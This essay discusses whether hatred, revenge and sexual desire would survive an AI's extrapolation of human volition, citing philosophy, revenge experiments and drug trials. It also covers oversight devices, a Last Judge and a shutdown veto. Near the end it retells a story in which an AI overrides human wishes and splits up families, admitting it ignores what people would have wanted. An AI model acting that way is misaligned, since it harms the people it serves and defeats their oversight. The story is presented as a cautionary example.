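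Some hostile wishes would disappear even if the person had no desire to become better. Arbital describes someone who believes they want green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of their heart. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change their mind. Another person wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations persuades them otherwise. Neither self-knowledge nor argument would change the mind of a man who read the printout and said that he did hate those people and that they deserved it.

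### Human and humane

Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they, as humans, wish they were. He wants CEV to include both. The things he values in humanity include sexuality, naughtiness and juvenile mischief as well as compassion and fairness, so being humane does not require being saintly. The standard for what is humane lies within human minds. Fred's humane self comes from wishes he already has, wherever he got them, and the extrapolation would have nothing to start from in a person with no such wishes.

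Yudkowsky rejects the seemingly simpler option of extrapolating people's compassion and leaving out their hatred. Anyone who proposes this has already used a human brain to judge that compassion is good and hatred is bad, so the extrapolation can find that judgement there, as part of people's wish to be better. If most people share the judgement, the programmers don't need to add it. If most people would reject it even after extrapolation, adding it would impose the programmers' values on everyone else.

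He also worries that every addition makes the procedure more complicated and might mistakenly rule out something that made more sense than the programmers realised. Anger at injustice is a plausible example. Editing every hostile feeling out of an American abolitionist in 1850 might have removed part of what kept him working against slavery.

Yudkowsky tests his own restraint by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would not want them to delete whatever human feelings they considered wicked, so he does not allow himself to do it either. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he says about the subject is that programmers should not write their favourite values into an AI.

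The philosopher Michael Prinzing proposes almost the opposite, which is to instruct the AI to love humanity. The compassion would then be the AI's own, and nobody would have to decide in advance whether to include Fred's hatred in an extrapolation. But someone, or the AI itself, would still have to work out what a being that loved both Fred and Steve should do when Fred asked for help.

Yudkowsky's refusal is not absolute. If plain extrapolation gave a terrible result, he would let the programmers try another starting point, such as an idealised generic human with "an initial push toward altruism". He allows them about three tries in total, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). The programmers also choose to include the clause about the people we wished we were. This clause lets people's wishes about themselves override their other desires,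 and without it Fred's hatred might survive. Including it requires an argument that such wishes should take priority.

### Whether a disowned desire counts for less

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known argument in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He imagines a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and he has a second-order desire to be moved by the wish not to take it. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins, and a willing addict, who is glad to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it weakened.

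Fred hates Steve but wishes he did not. Suppose that his cousin also hates Steve and enjoys it, while his brother hates Steve and has never considered whether he wants to. Extrapolating each man's wish to be better would weaken Fred's hatred, leave the cousin's unchanged and give no guidance about the brother's.

Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that Frankfurt's two addicts both lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express who they are. This difference matters for Arbital's version of CEV, which relies partly on self-control. More self-control would help Fred leave Steve alone, but it might make his cousin a more patient and effective enemy.

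Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still only desires. Adding them to a conflict creates more competing desires without giving any of them special authority. Fred might want not to hate Steve, but also think this wish is cowardly and want to be rid of it. Frankfurt answers that a person can stop this regress by identifying decisively with one of their desires. Watson finds this arbitrary, because someone could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings.

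Watson distinguishes what people want from what they value. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing humiliatingly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. However strong this urge is, the player does not think that acting on it would be good in any way.

Watson's distinction leaves the verdict on Fred unchanged, because Yudkowsky gave Fred a moral belief about hatred as well as a hope of losing it. The distinction would matter for a politician who wished he were less hateful only because his temper lost him votes. He has the right second-order desire but sees nothing wrong with hatred. Neither philosopher's test guarantees a peaceful result. Hamlet, for example, reproaches himself for being slow to avenge his father. If an AI made him more like the person he wished he were, he might kill his uncle sooner. Watson's test would lead to the same result if Hamlet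 also sincerely valued vengeance.

A more serious problem is that the motive a person disowns can be better than the principle they endorse, as Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Her example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. Huck believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, and his conscience troubles him so much that he decides to report Jim. But when he meets two men looking for runaway slaves, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and then blames himself for being weak. Arpaly argues that Huck acts well and for a good reason, because he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, even though he has no principle that would let him say so.

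An AI that made Huck more the person he wished he were might therefore hand Jim over. More knowledge could prevent this, since Huck has many false beliefs, including about what will happen to his soul. If the AI corrected those beliefs before asking what sort of person he wanted to be, he might answer differently. Yudkowsky's essay offers some support for this order. He says that you can't ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because that is circular, but you can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then put the question again to the self who gave that answer.

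Knowledge may not be enough, since many slave owners knew a lot about the people they enslaved. When we extrapolate what someone would want, we should therefore treat a motive they disown as possible evidence of something they care about, and find out what it responds to. Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in responds to their friendship and to what would happen to Jim if he were caught. If Fred's hatred would fade once Steve stopped hurting people, it is partly a response to the harm, and Fred's concern about that harm should survive when the hatred goes. If Fred would hate Steve just as much after Steve had reformed, there is less in the hatred to preserve.

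### Drive or tactic

Fred's hatred is directed only at Steve, and he could lose it while remaining ready to attack other people. Whether that readiness would survive depends partly on whether aggression is a drive or a tactic that serves other motives. Aunger and Curtis take the second view of fighting, and the psychologist Michael McCullough takes a similar view of revenge. His *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) argues that "revenge wants deterrence" and that institutions could provide it by other means. If McCullough is right, Fred would have little use for revenge once he could rely on the police to stop Steve. He could give it up and keep his fear of Steve, his love for his family and his sense of justice.

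According to an older theory, frustration creates an internal pressure that aggression releases, making further aggression less likely. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) calls this the hydraulic model. On this model, even an idealised Fred would need a safe outlet, such as a punching bag, whenever life frustrated him.

The psychologist Brad Bushman tested the idea with a real punching bag. As Carlsmith and colleagues describe the experiment, participants first received insulting comments from a fellow student on an essay they had written. Some then hit the bag. Later, all participants could blast the student with unpleasant noise during a competitive game. Hitting the bag made participants more aggressive in the game. Those who had imagined the bag was the other student were more aggressive than those who had thought about the health benefits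 of the exercise.

This is good evidence against the hydraulic model, but a drive need not be hydraulic. Hunger works largely by making food attractive, and a first mouthful can increase the desire for a second. If some people have an appetite for hurting others, using the punching bag might have strengthened it. The two views still lead to different predictions about an idealised person. If aggression is a tactic, people should lose interest in it once they can get what they want in other ways, whereas if it is an appetite, some people would keep looking for victims even when they were safe, respected and had nothing to gain.

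Another experiment suggests that some people use aggression to manage their own feelings. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips (2001) made participants angry and gave them a chance to retaliate. Those who believed that aggression relieves anger retaliated more severely, but the difference disappeared when participants thought they had taken a pill that would freeze their mood. They had apparently been retaliating to cheer themselves up. An idealised person who knew a better way to improve their mood would have less reason to retaliate.

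McCullough's claim about deterrence is harder to apply to extrapolation, because it may describe what revenge evolved for rather than what avengers want. The two can differ, as they do with the taste for sugar. Carlsmith's earlier studies found that people judging an offence from the outside, like jurors, try to give the offender what he deserves and show little interest in deterring anyone. Suppose that Steve moves permanently to an uninhabited island and nobody will ever hear of him again. Hurting him there could not deter anyone. If Fred still wanted him to suffer, deterrence might explain why people have vengeful feelings, but achieving deterrence would not satisfy Fred's.

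A 2026 forum post, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, relies on a version of the tactic view. It argues that autocrats commit many of their worst acts, such as crushing rivals and buying off cronies, to stay in power. It says that even a dictator has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty, and would probably choose a flourishing world once he was secure and had reflected for long enough. Some commenters reply that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. Another worry in the discussion is that a zealot might still want sinners to suffer after losing the religious beliefs that first justified it, because their suffering had become part of how he pictured a just world.

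Nobody in that discussion has evidence of what a dictator would want after ideal reflection, and it would be hard to get any. One commenter suggests a useful test, asking whether a person would still want something if it didn't make them feel good. Parents look after their children even when it is miserable, but the commenter guesses that people would stop lording it over others if they didn't enjoy it. Researchers can at least study the feelings that go with hurting an enemy.

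### Whether revenge feels as good as people expect

Carlsmith and colleagues studied small acts of revenge in an investment game. In their first experiment, 48 university students each believed they were playing with three others. In each round, players decided how much to invest in a common fund, which grew by 40% and was then divided equally among the four. The group earned the most if everyone invested, but each player could earn more by keeping their own money and still taking a share of what the others had put in.

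The other players were really computer programs. One of them invested 50 cents at the start, sent everyone a message urging them to cooperate, and then stopped cooperating. This "free rider" finished with $5.59, while the real participants averaged $2.51. After the researchers excluded three participants who had also taken advantage of the others, 15 remained in each of three conditions. The first group could pay to punish other players, and every five cents they spent cost the target 15 cents. The second group never heard about punishment. The third group, the forecasters, imagined that they could punish and predicted how they would feel.

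Fourteen of the 15 people who could punish the free rider did so. They then felt worse than the people who had not had the chance. Participants rated their mood just after the game and again ten minutes later, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from one to seven, with higher scores meaning a better mood.

| | Punished the free rider | Saw another player punish | No punishment |
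|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, actual mood | 3.52 | not tested | 4.79 |
| First experiment, predicted mood | 4.53 | not tested | not tested |
| Second study, predicted mood | 4.33 | 4.76 | 2.36 |
| Third experiment, actual mood | 3.74 | 4.33 | 4.58 |
| Third experiment, predicted mood | 4.43 | 4.39 | not tested |

In the second study, 98 students read about the game and predicted how they would feel. They expected to feel terrible if the free rider went unpunished, with a mood of 2.36, but the people who actually went through this in the other experiments averaged 4.79 and 4.58. This may have been the students' largest error, though the comparison is rough because they were different people and only imagined the game. It suggests that people overestimate how much an unpunished wrong will bother them, as well as how good punishing it will feel.

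Part of the reason seems to be that punishing keeps the offence in mind. Right after the first experiment, everyone was thinking about the free rider a lot. Ten minutes later, people who had punished her still rated how much they were thinking about her at 4.33 out of 7, compared with 2.67 for those who had no chance to punish her. The third experiment, with 75 students, found a similar gap. In that experiment, people who watched another player punish the free rider were also in a better mood than those who punished her themselves, which the forecasters had not expected. However, the statistical evidence that rumination caused the bad mood was only marginal, and the researchers think that bad moods also caused rumination.

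Punishers did not learn this from experience. All of those in the first experiment thought they would have felt even worse if they had not been allowed to punish. So if an AI asked people whether revenge had helped, they would say that it had. Brain imaging could also mislead the AI. Carlsmith and colleagues cite a study by de Quervain and others (2004), which found activity in the dorsal striatum, a region linked to reward, while people were deciding whether to punish someone who had broken a norm. They interpret the activity as expected pleasure, but it might instead reflect "wanting" in Berridge's sense, without any pleasure.

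These experiments were small, with around 15 students in most conditions, and the offence was a stranger's selfishness over a few dollars. The comparison group never heard about the chance to punish, so some of the difference in mood may have come from the offer itself. The results are weak evidence of how someone would feel after avenging a murdered child.

Later work is more mixed. Eadeh, Peak and Lambert describe revenge as bittersweet because it can bring both satisfaction and discontent. A single mood score can hide this mixture, although the punishers in the first experiment scored worse on every pleasant and unpleasant feeling that the researchers measured. The pleasure may also be brief. McCullough compares successful revenge to the exhilaration of winning the Super Bowl, and someone who feels that in the evening can still be irritable the next morning. In-Mind's *On the dark and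 bright sides to vengeance* argues that revenge can reduce aggressive thoughts and behaviour even though it tends to increase negative feelings. If so, the hydraulic model may be partly right about revenge against the person who provoked the anger, even though it was wrong about punching bags.

The free rider also never responded to her punishment. *Get the Message* (Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, 2014) found that people were most satisfied after punishing an offender when the offender acknowledged the reason for the punishment and showed a change of heart. Participants who knew whether the offender would respond this way could accurately predict how satisfied they would be. Perhaps many people who seek revenge want the offender to understand that he did wrong, and know no way to tell him except by hurting him.

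Knowing all this would affect people differently depending on why they want revenge. Someone who wants it to feel better is like Fred choosing the wrong box, and may lose interest on learning that it won't work. Someone who wants the offender to admit wrongdoing may come to prefer a frank meeting. But someone who thinks that Steve deserves to suffer never claimed that hurting him would be pleasant, so the mood scores are no reason for that person to stop.

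### Adding up love and hatred

Some hatreds would therefore probably survive extrapolation. But Yudkowsky thinks CEV favours love because it requires agreement. He writes that the hatreds in the Middle East and Northern Ireland cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce one another like the photons in a laser.

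He gives no formula, but simple addition shows when the idea works. Take 100 people, of whom 48 are Reds, 48 are Blues and four wish everyone well. Each Red casts one vote for the Reds to flourish and one vote against the Blues flourishing. Each Blue does the reverse, and each well-wisher votes for both groups. The totals are:

- Reds flourish: 48 − 48 + 4 = +4
- Blues flourish: 48 − 48 + 4 = +4

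The four well-wishers decide the outcome, and both groups flourish even though 96 people wanted one of the groups to suffer. With 80 Reds, 20 Blues and no well-wishers, the Reds' total is 80 − 20 = +60 and the Blues' is 20 − 80 = −60. Turning four of the Reds into well-wishers raises the Blues' total only to 20 − 76 + 4 = −52.

The Blues' wish to flourish is therefore what offsets the Reds' hatred, and the result depends on how strong each is. The two hatreds do not strictly cancel each other, because the Reds' hatred is about what happens to the Blues and the Blues' hatred is about what happens to the Reds. If everyone in the evenly divided population hated the other side 1.2 times as much as they cared about their own, each group's total would be 48 + 4 − 57.6 = −5.6, and both would suffer. But 20 Blues would be safe among 80 Reds if each Red's hatred were less than a quarter as strong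 as each Blue's wish to flourish.

More groups can make things worse. If ten groups of ten people each hate all outsiders, every group's total is 10 − 90 = −80. A small minority that everyone else dislikes is in a similar position, even if all the other groups get along. Yudkowsky's argument works best for two evenly matched enemies who care about themselves at least as much as they hate each other.

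In addition to relying on cancellation, he expects extrapolation to increase agreement by correcting people's factual mistakes, improving their thinking and reducing the influence of impulses they wish they didn't have. This would help more in a population of Freds than in a population of people like his cousin.

The rule for combining wishes also matters. Arbital mentions Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each participant has limited influence and can use it on whatever matters most to them. A small minority who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could then stop it, because most other people would gain little from the cruelty. But people with intense hatred can exploit the same model. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this problem. In Bostrom's original version, the participants bargain knowing that a randomly chosen one of them will become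 dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% everything in return for being left alone. Yudkowsky accepts that this rules out using a random dictator as the fallback.

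### An unkind majority

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people were kind, or would become kind when extrapolated. The other 80% would not vote to harm themselves, but they might allow anyone with enough computing power to use it however they liked, including to create and torture innocent minds. Among existing voters, only the 20% who cared about fairness would lose by this rule. The majority might also change the procedure to exclude the minority, or to make sure its members grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

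The created minds are worse off than the Blues because they do not exist when the AI counts people's wishes, so they cannot add their own wish to flourish. They could fare badly even if the majority did not hate them but simply did not care. Yudkowsky's intuition is that most people wish to be better, but he calls this "worthless reasoning" because kind people are more likely to be remembered and written about.

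The rule that made it easier to forbid than to command would give a minority some protection. If each objection counts five times as much as a demand, and 80 Reds want the AI to harm 20 Blues, the total is 80 − 5 × 20 = −20, and the AI refuses. But the Reds may be able to harm the Blues without the AI's help. If the Blues ask it to step in, the Reds become the objectors, and the total is 20 − 5 × 80 = −380. The Blues' request might get more weight because it also aims to prevent something, but the essay doesn't explain how much the Reds' strong opposition should count against this.

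Yudkowsky demoted this rule because he thought it created too much inertia. He wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the programmers' first attempt without compromising with everyone who objected. That makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it also makes it easier for an unkind majority to exclude the minority.

He did not replace the rule with a list of rights. He expects humanity's extrapolated volition to adopt a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds all later generations, but he won't write it himself because, he says, he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

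The remaining protection is a person Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge. Before the AI acts irrevocably, someone chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The judge could not ask for changes, because that would give one person control over the future. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He was not sure the finished theory would need a Last Judge, and he thought setting one up safely would be difficult. In Arbital's version, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the judge could not pass anything else they learned to the programmers.

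A judge might also reject a good future. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would be appalled that federal law had imposed the abolition of slavery on every state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might therefore have said no. Today's judge would have to distinguish cruelty from what was merely unfamiliar. That should be easy if the Reds were openly tormenting the Blues, but a rule that let people do as they liked with their own computers might look harmless until the judge saw what they used them for.

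Arbital later added a more elaborate check for the case in which most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition. It then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to building it, and these extrapolated contributors can only accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject this result too, the AI shuts down.

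Arbital defends the exclusion as poetic justice, because someone who would act without regard for others can hardly complain when others do the same to them. The exclusion is still close to leaving out hatred by hand, which Yudkowsky refused to do in 2004, although the programmers would use it only if the first attempt failed. But it targets disregard for others rather than hatred. A man who despised all his neighbours but would respect their wishes if he ruled them would keep his full say, while someone who hated nobody but would ignore everyone else would lose part of theirs. Fred's cousin, who relishes his hatred of Steve and may be kind to everyone else, would presumably lose only the part of him that would hurt Steve if nothing stopped him.

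## Sexual desire: why the starting point can decide the answer

People who have lost their sexual desire disagree about whether they are better off. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks the elderly Cephalus whether life is harder towards its end. Cephalus remembers someone asking the playwright Sophocles how love suited his age. Sophocles replied that he was glad to be rid of it and felt "as if I had escaped from a mad and furious master". Cephalus agrees and applies the remark to other desires. When these desires relax, he says, old age frees us from "many a raving master" (translation given in Sententiae Antiquae's *A Sophoclean Sex Sententia*, 2016).

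In Plato's account, Cephalus's friends feel differently. When they meet, they complain that they can no longer eat or drink and that the pleasures of youth and love have gone. Cephalus blames their characters rather than their age. He may be right, but if so, neither Sophocles nor the friends are a good guide to what anyone else would want, because how a man feels about the loss depends on what he was like before it.

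Sophocles had at least lived both with sexual desire and without it. But he gave his verdict after the desire had gone, so it is poor evidence of what he would have chosen at thirty.

### Men who asked for less

Age weakened Sophocles's sexual desire over decades, but doctors can now do this with drugs in days. Degarelix, a prostate cancer drug, reduces testosterone to castration levels within three days. Landgren, Malki and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*, tested it in Sweden on 52 men with paedophilic disorder, a recurrent sexual attraction to prepubescent children that causes distress or other bad consequences. The researchers recruited the men, who had all sought help, through a national helpline for unwanted sexuality. They randomly assigned half to degarelix and half to a placebo, and neither the men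 nor the people assessing them knew who had received which.

The researchers scored each man's risk of abusing a child from 0 to 15, based on his attraction to children, sexual preoccupation, self-regulation, empathy and his own estimate of what he might do. They also interviewed the men about the injection.

| | Degarelix (26 men) | Placebo (26 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk score before the injection | 7.3 | 7.8 |
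| Average risk score after 2 weeks | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Average risk score after 10 weeks | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Reported good effects on sexuality | 20 | 11 |
| Reported bad effects on sexuality | 11 | 4 |
| Reported bad effects on the body | 23 | 11 |
| Wanted another injection | 15 yes, 9 no | 9 yes, 17 no |

The drug reduced the men's attraction to children and their sexual preoccupation, but not their problems with empathy or self-regulation. After ten weeks, 15 of the men on degarelix said they felt no sexual attraction to minors, compared with three on placebo. The score depends heavily on what the men reported, and nobody has checked it against actual abuse. The average fall in the score was also smaller than the five points the researchers had set in advance as clinically significant.

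Most of the men on degarelix wanted to continue despite side effects that were sometimes serious. Two men went to hospital with suicidal thoughts. Those who declined gave reasons including the effects on their bodies and sexuality, and two felt the drug had already done what they wanted. Nine men on placebo also wanted another injection, so some of the men who said yes were probably hoping for a benefit rather than reporting one.

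The 15 had sought help for an attraction to children, and the drug could weaken that attraction only by weakening the rest of their sexuality too, so they shouldn't be counted as rejecting sexual desire itself. Only 11 of the 52 men were attracted exclusively to prepubescent children. The others had desires they might have preferred to keep, and a more precise drug might have made that possible.

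*Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which another testosterone-lowering drug, leuprolide, reduced sexual desire in sex offenders within a month. Some jurisdictions impose such treatment as a sentence. If a man accepts it to stay out of prison, his acceptance is weak evidence of whether he wants the desire. The Swedish men were under no court order, so their answers are better evidence.

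### People who want it back

Other people go to a doctor because they want more desire. Psychiatrists have diagnosed people who are distressed by their low desire with hypoactive sexual desire disorder. *Clinical trial evidence on emerging pharmacological therapies for hypoactive sexual desire disorder*, a 2026 review of registered trials in women, found that results varied between drugs. Trials of flibanserin, one of the drugs, met their main goals, which included raising scores for sexual desire.

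In the trials behind flibanserin's approval in the United States in 2015, women who took the drug had between half and one more satisfying sexual event a month than women who took a placebo. Their desire scores rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points more, on a scale from 1.2 to 6. These women wanted to want sex, but the drug gave most of them only a little of what they had hoped for, so few of them can tell us how it feels to get the drive back in full.

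Antidepressants provide another comparison, because some people who take them lose part of their sexual lives as a side effect. *Sexual dysfunction associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in adults with depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled three studies of the most common type of antidepressant, with 701 participants. Those taking the drugs were 17% less likely to report sexual satisfaction than those taking a placebo. The drugs also seemed to reduce desire, but that result could have been due to chance.

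Some of these patients try to reverse the effect. *Pharmacological treatment of antidepressant-induced sexual dysfunction in women* reviews randomised trials in 255 women that tested adding bupropion, an antidepressant that works differently. One trial found better sexual function overall, and another found more desire. *The Off-Label Use of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Sexual Behavior Management* describes a trial in which men took short breaks from their antidepressants. Among the 50 of 63 men who finished, the breaks improved erections and sexual satisfaction without significantly changing mental health. The men knew whether they were taking breaks, which may have influenced their reports.

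These patients were all dissatisfied with the change or with their low desire, but many asexual people, who feel little or no sexual attraction to anyone, are content as they are. When someone suggests a drug or therapy to give them desire, those who are content often reply that nothing is missing and that the suggestion treats them as ill. Other asexual people would consider it, for example to make life easier with a partner who wants sex. These public statements come mostly from people active in asexual communities, who may be more settled in their views than someone who has never heard the word "asexual". The American diagnostic manual now excludes a diagnosis of desire disorder when a person's lifelong lack of desire is better explained by their identifying as asexual.

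The contented asexual person and Cephalus's unhappy friends both lack sexual desire, but the friends remember having it, while the asexual person may never have felt it. A woman who seeks treatment for low desire may also miss what desire did for her, such as keeping her close to her husband. Whether people miss a drive seems to depend more on what they had before and what it did for them than on its absence.

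### Two stable answers

The trials recruited people who were unhappy with their level of desire. Someone who enjoys sex and is glad to want it would not have enrolled, nor would a contented asexual person. If an AI extrapolated what these two people wanted, each might endorse the level of desire they started with.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Rate desire from 0 to 10, and suppose that after each year of reflection people choose a new level for themselves. Those above 4 value what desire brings them and move halfway towards 8. Those below 4 value being free of it and move halfway towards 1. Their choices over three years would be:

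- Starting at 6: 7, then 7.5, then 7.75
- Starting at 3: 2, then 1.5, then 1.25

Both people end up close to a level they would choose again. They can have the same facts and reason equally well, and another century of thought would not change either one's mind. Real people will not follow a rule this neat, and some would change direction along the way. But two careful extrapolations could still reach different stable answers.

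An AI might not notice that the answer depends on the person's starting level of desire. Someone who would be satisfied either way is not muddled in Yudkowsky's sense, and spread would also be low, because each extrapolation leads predictably to one answer. To find the disagreement, the AI would have to extrapolate from several starting levels of desire for the same person and compare the results.

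If the AI starts with people as they are, its answer may depend on when it models them, because a person's sexual desire can change from one month to the next. Suppose Fred starts taking an antidepressant in March and loses interest in sex. An AI that models his mind in February may predict that he would want to keep his desire, while one that models it in April may predict that he would be happy without it. We would probably want the February result, because he took the drug for his mood and didn't choose its effect on his desire. If he had taken degarelix to lose the desire, there would be a stronger case for the April result.

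Ageing raises the same problem within a single extrapolation. If the AI models Fred growing up for another fifty years and ages his body too, he may come to agree with Sophocles, but he may not if it keeps his body at thirty. The instruction to let him grow up is compatible with both, so the answer could depend on a decision about simulated hormones that the programmers thought was merely technical.

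In the 2004 essay on CEV, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait when humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made. For sexual desire, this would mean letting people change their own level and change it back. Fred with his desire and Fred without it might agree on that policy, since neither has to live at the other's level. This policy works less well for people who don't exist yet, because somebody has to decide, or leave to chance, how much desire they will start with.

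### Testing a preference for what we already have

Perhaps each person endorses their own level of sexual desire merely because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check for this status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

One of their examples looks a lot like the disagreement about desire. Researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose between six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had a reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% kept their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Some customers may have had different needs, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

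Bostrom and Ord's test applies to anything that can go up or down:

1. Take a proposed change that seems bad overall, such as an increase.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If that seems bad too, explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If no good explanation is available, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that very few possible levels of a quantity are better than the levels just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the current level were one of them.

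Suppose a safe drug could raise everyone's sexual desire by a tenth. A critic says this would be bad because people would be more distracted and make more unwanted advances. The critic also objects to lowering desire by a tenth, because couples would lose some pleasure and closeness. The critic now has to explain why the present level is the best.

Bostrom and Ord consider four types of explanation for why the current level of desire might be best. One is that evolution has already found the best level. This is weak for desire because, as they point out, what spreads our genes need not make our lives go well. Another is that change is risky, but an unexpected result could also be good, so someone who opposes change would have to show that the bad possibilities outweigh the good ones. A third is that a change might turn someone into a different person, but a tenth more or less desire seems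 unlikely to do that.

Transition costs are a better explanation. Bostrom and Ord grant that making everyone four inches taller might be pointless, because clothes and buildings are designed for people of our present height. Couples have likewise arranged their lives around how much each partner wants sex. But this is a reason to keep the present level only where the arrangement works. If one partner wants sex daily and the other monthly, bringing either partner's desire closer to the other's might help. The critic can therefore defend keeping the average level of desire more easily than keeping every individual's level.

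Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which allows for these costs. In their example, a poison in the water threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent enhancement to cancel it out. Years later the poison clears, so intelligence will rise above its old level. Almost nobody would poison the water again to prevent the rise. Bostrom and Ord take that as a strong reason to think the enhancement would have been good from the start.

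Now suppose the poison had lowered sexual desire, and people had taken a drug to restore it. Once the poison was gone, they could stop the drug and return to their old level, or keep taking it and have more desire than before. Many would stop, without seeming foolish. More intelligence helps with almost anything a person wants to do, whereas more desire helps only if it suits the rest of their life. The double test therefore gives no general reason to want more desire, and a version in which the poison raised desire and the drug lowered it would probably give none to want less.

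Neither test helps much in judging the complete loss of desire, which Sophocles welcomed. Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less decisive for large changes, since it is less surprising if the present level is better than both a much lower and a much higher one. Rejecting both the abolition and the doubling of desire therefore need not suggest bias. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognised, and that they missed one way of meeting its challenge.

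### When attachment is a reason

Bostrom and Ord think that preferring what we already have is not always an error. In another experiment they discuss, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. When offered a swap, about 90% kept what they had, although roughly half would be expected to prefer the other gift. They may have become fond of what they were given, which would be a legitimate reason to keep it.

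Bostrom and Ord set such feelings aside because they want to judge what would be best overall, not record what people happen to like. But an AI that extrapolates volition has to take them into account, because people's attachments are part of what it has to extrapolate.

A woman might want to keep her sexual desire because it is part of how she loves her husband. If she had been asexual, she might have been just as attached to a different life, but that doesn't make her present attachment irrational. A father would probably have loved another child just as much, but he still has good reason not to swap the one he has.

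Her attachment becomes a bias when she uses it to support claims about other people. If she concludes that nobody can be happy without sexual desire, contented asexual people are evidence against her. Sophocles would make the same mistake if he decided that every young man should be freed from sexual desire.

She could also be wrong about how she would feel without her desire. Bostrom and Ord mention evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. If she wants to keep her desire only because she expects to grieve for it for the rest of her life, an AI should correct that forecast and see what she wants then. If she still wants to keep it, knowing that she would eventually stop minding the loss, the AI should treat this as her considered wish, not as a bias to remove.

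### Perfect partners

An AI could leave people's sexual desire exactly as it is and still give them something they would hate, as in Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2*. Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell with the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, who tells him she was born five minutes ago. A withered figure, which turns out to be an AI, explains that it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else, and has made ideal partners for both.

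The AI's creator had asked it to make people happy, and had added 107 precautions, including one against tampering with minds. The AI worked out that men's and women's desires are too far apart for them to make each other as happy as possible. It couldn't change those desires, so it gave people new partners. Stephen, who has a wife, Helen, and a daughter, begs it to stop. It replies that it already knows how people would have wanted it programmed if they had understood the consequences, but that its program gives it no reason to care. One of the precautions shuts it down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. This happens moments after Stephen asks, but families have already been split between different planets.

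Stephen's new companion may suit his sexual desire better than Helen did. But he wants his marriage to Helen, with their promises and years together, and no other companion, however attractive, can give him that. The story barely covers gay people or fathers who miss their daughters, but this point does not depend on those gaps.

The AI predicts that people will be considerably happier starting about a week later. It also expects that Helen will not stay faithful during the decades it would take Stephen to reach her. If it asked Stephen in thirty years, he might say he loved his new partner and would not go back. His answer could be sincere, but it would no more justify what the AI did than Sophocles's relief would justify drugging a thirty-year-old against his will.

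Yudkowsky's essay *Interpersonal Entanglement* considers a milder version, in which people choose artificial lovers that have no minds. He objects that sex and romance as we know them involve another person, whose feelings affect ours and whose wishes we have to understand. Such a partner would satisfy the desire but remove most of what makes a relationship complicated and interesting. This view fits the 2004 essay, which lists sexuality alongside love, sympathy and "shared warmth and togetherness" as things worth defending.

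He does not conclude that people should keep their desires exactly as they are. He thinks that men and women want sex at different frequencies on average, and guesses that a few small changes to behaviour or desire, in both sexes, could solve 90% of the needless frustration. Altering the drive slightly would protect the relationship, which the AI in the story destroyed while leaving the drive alone. Many couples might prefer his solution, though they would have to agree on who should change.

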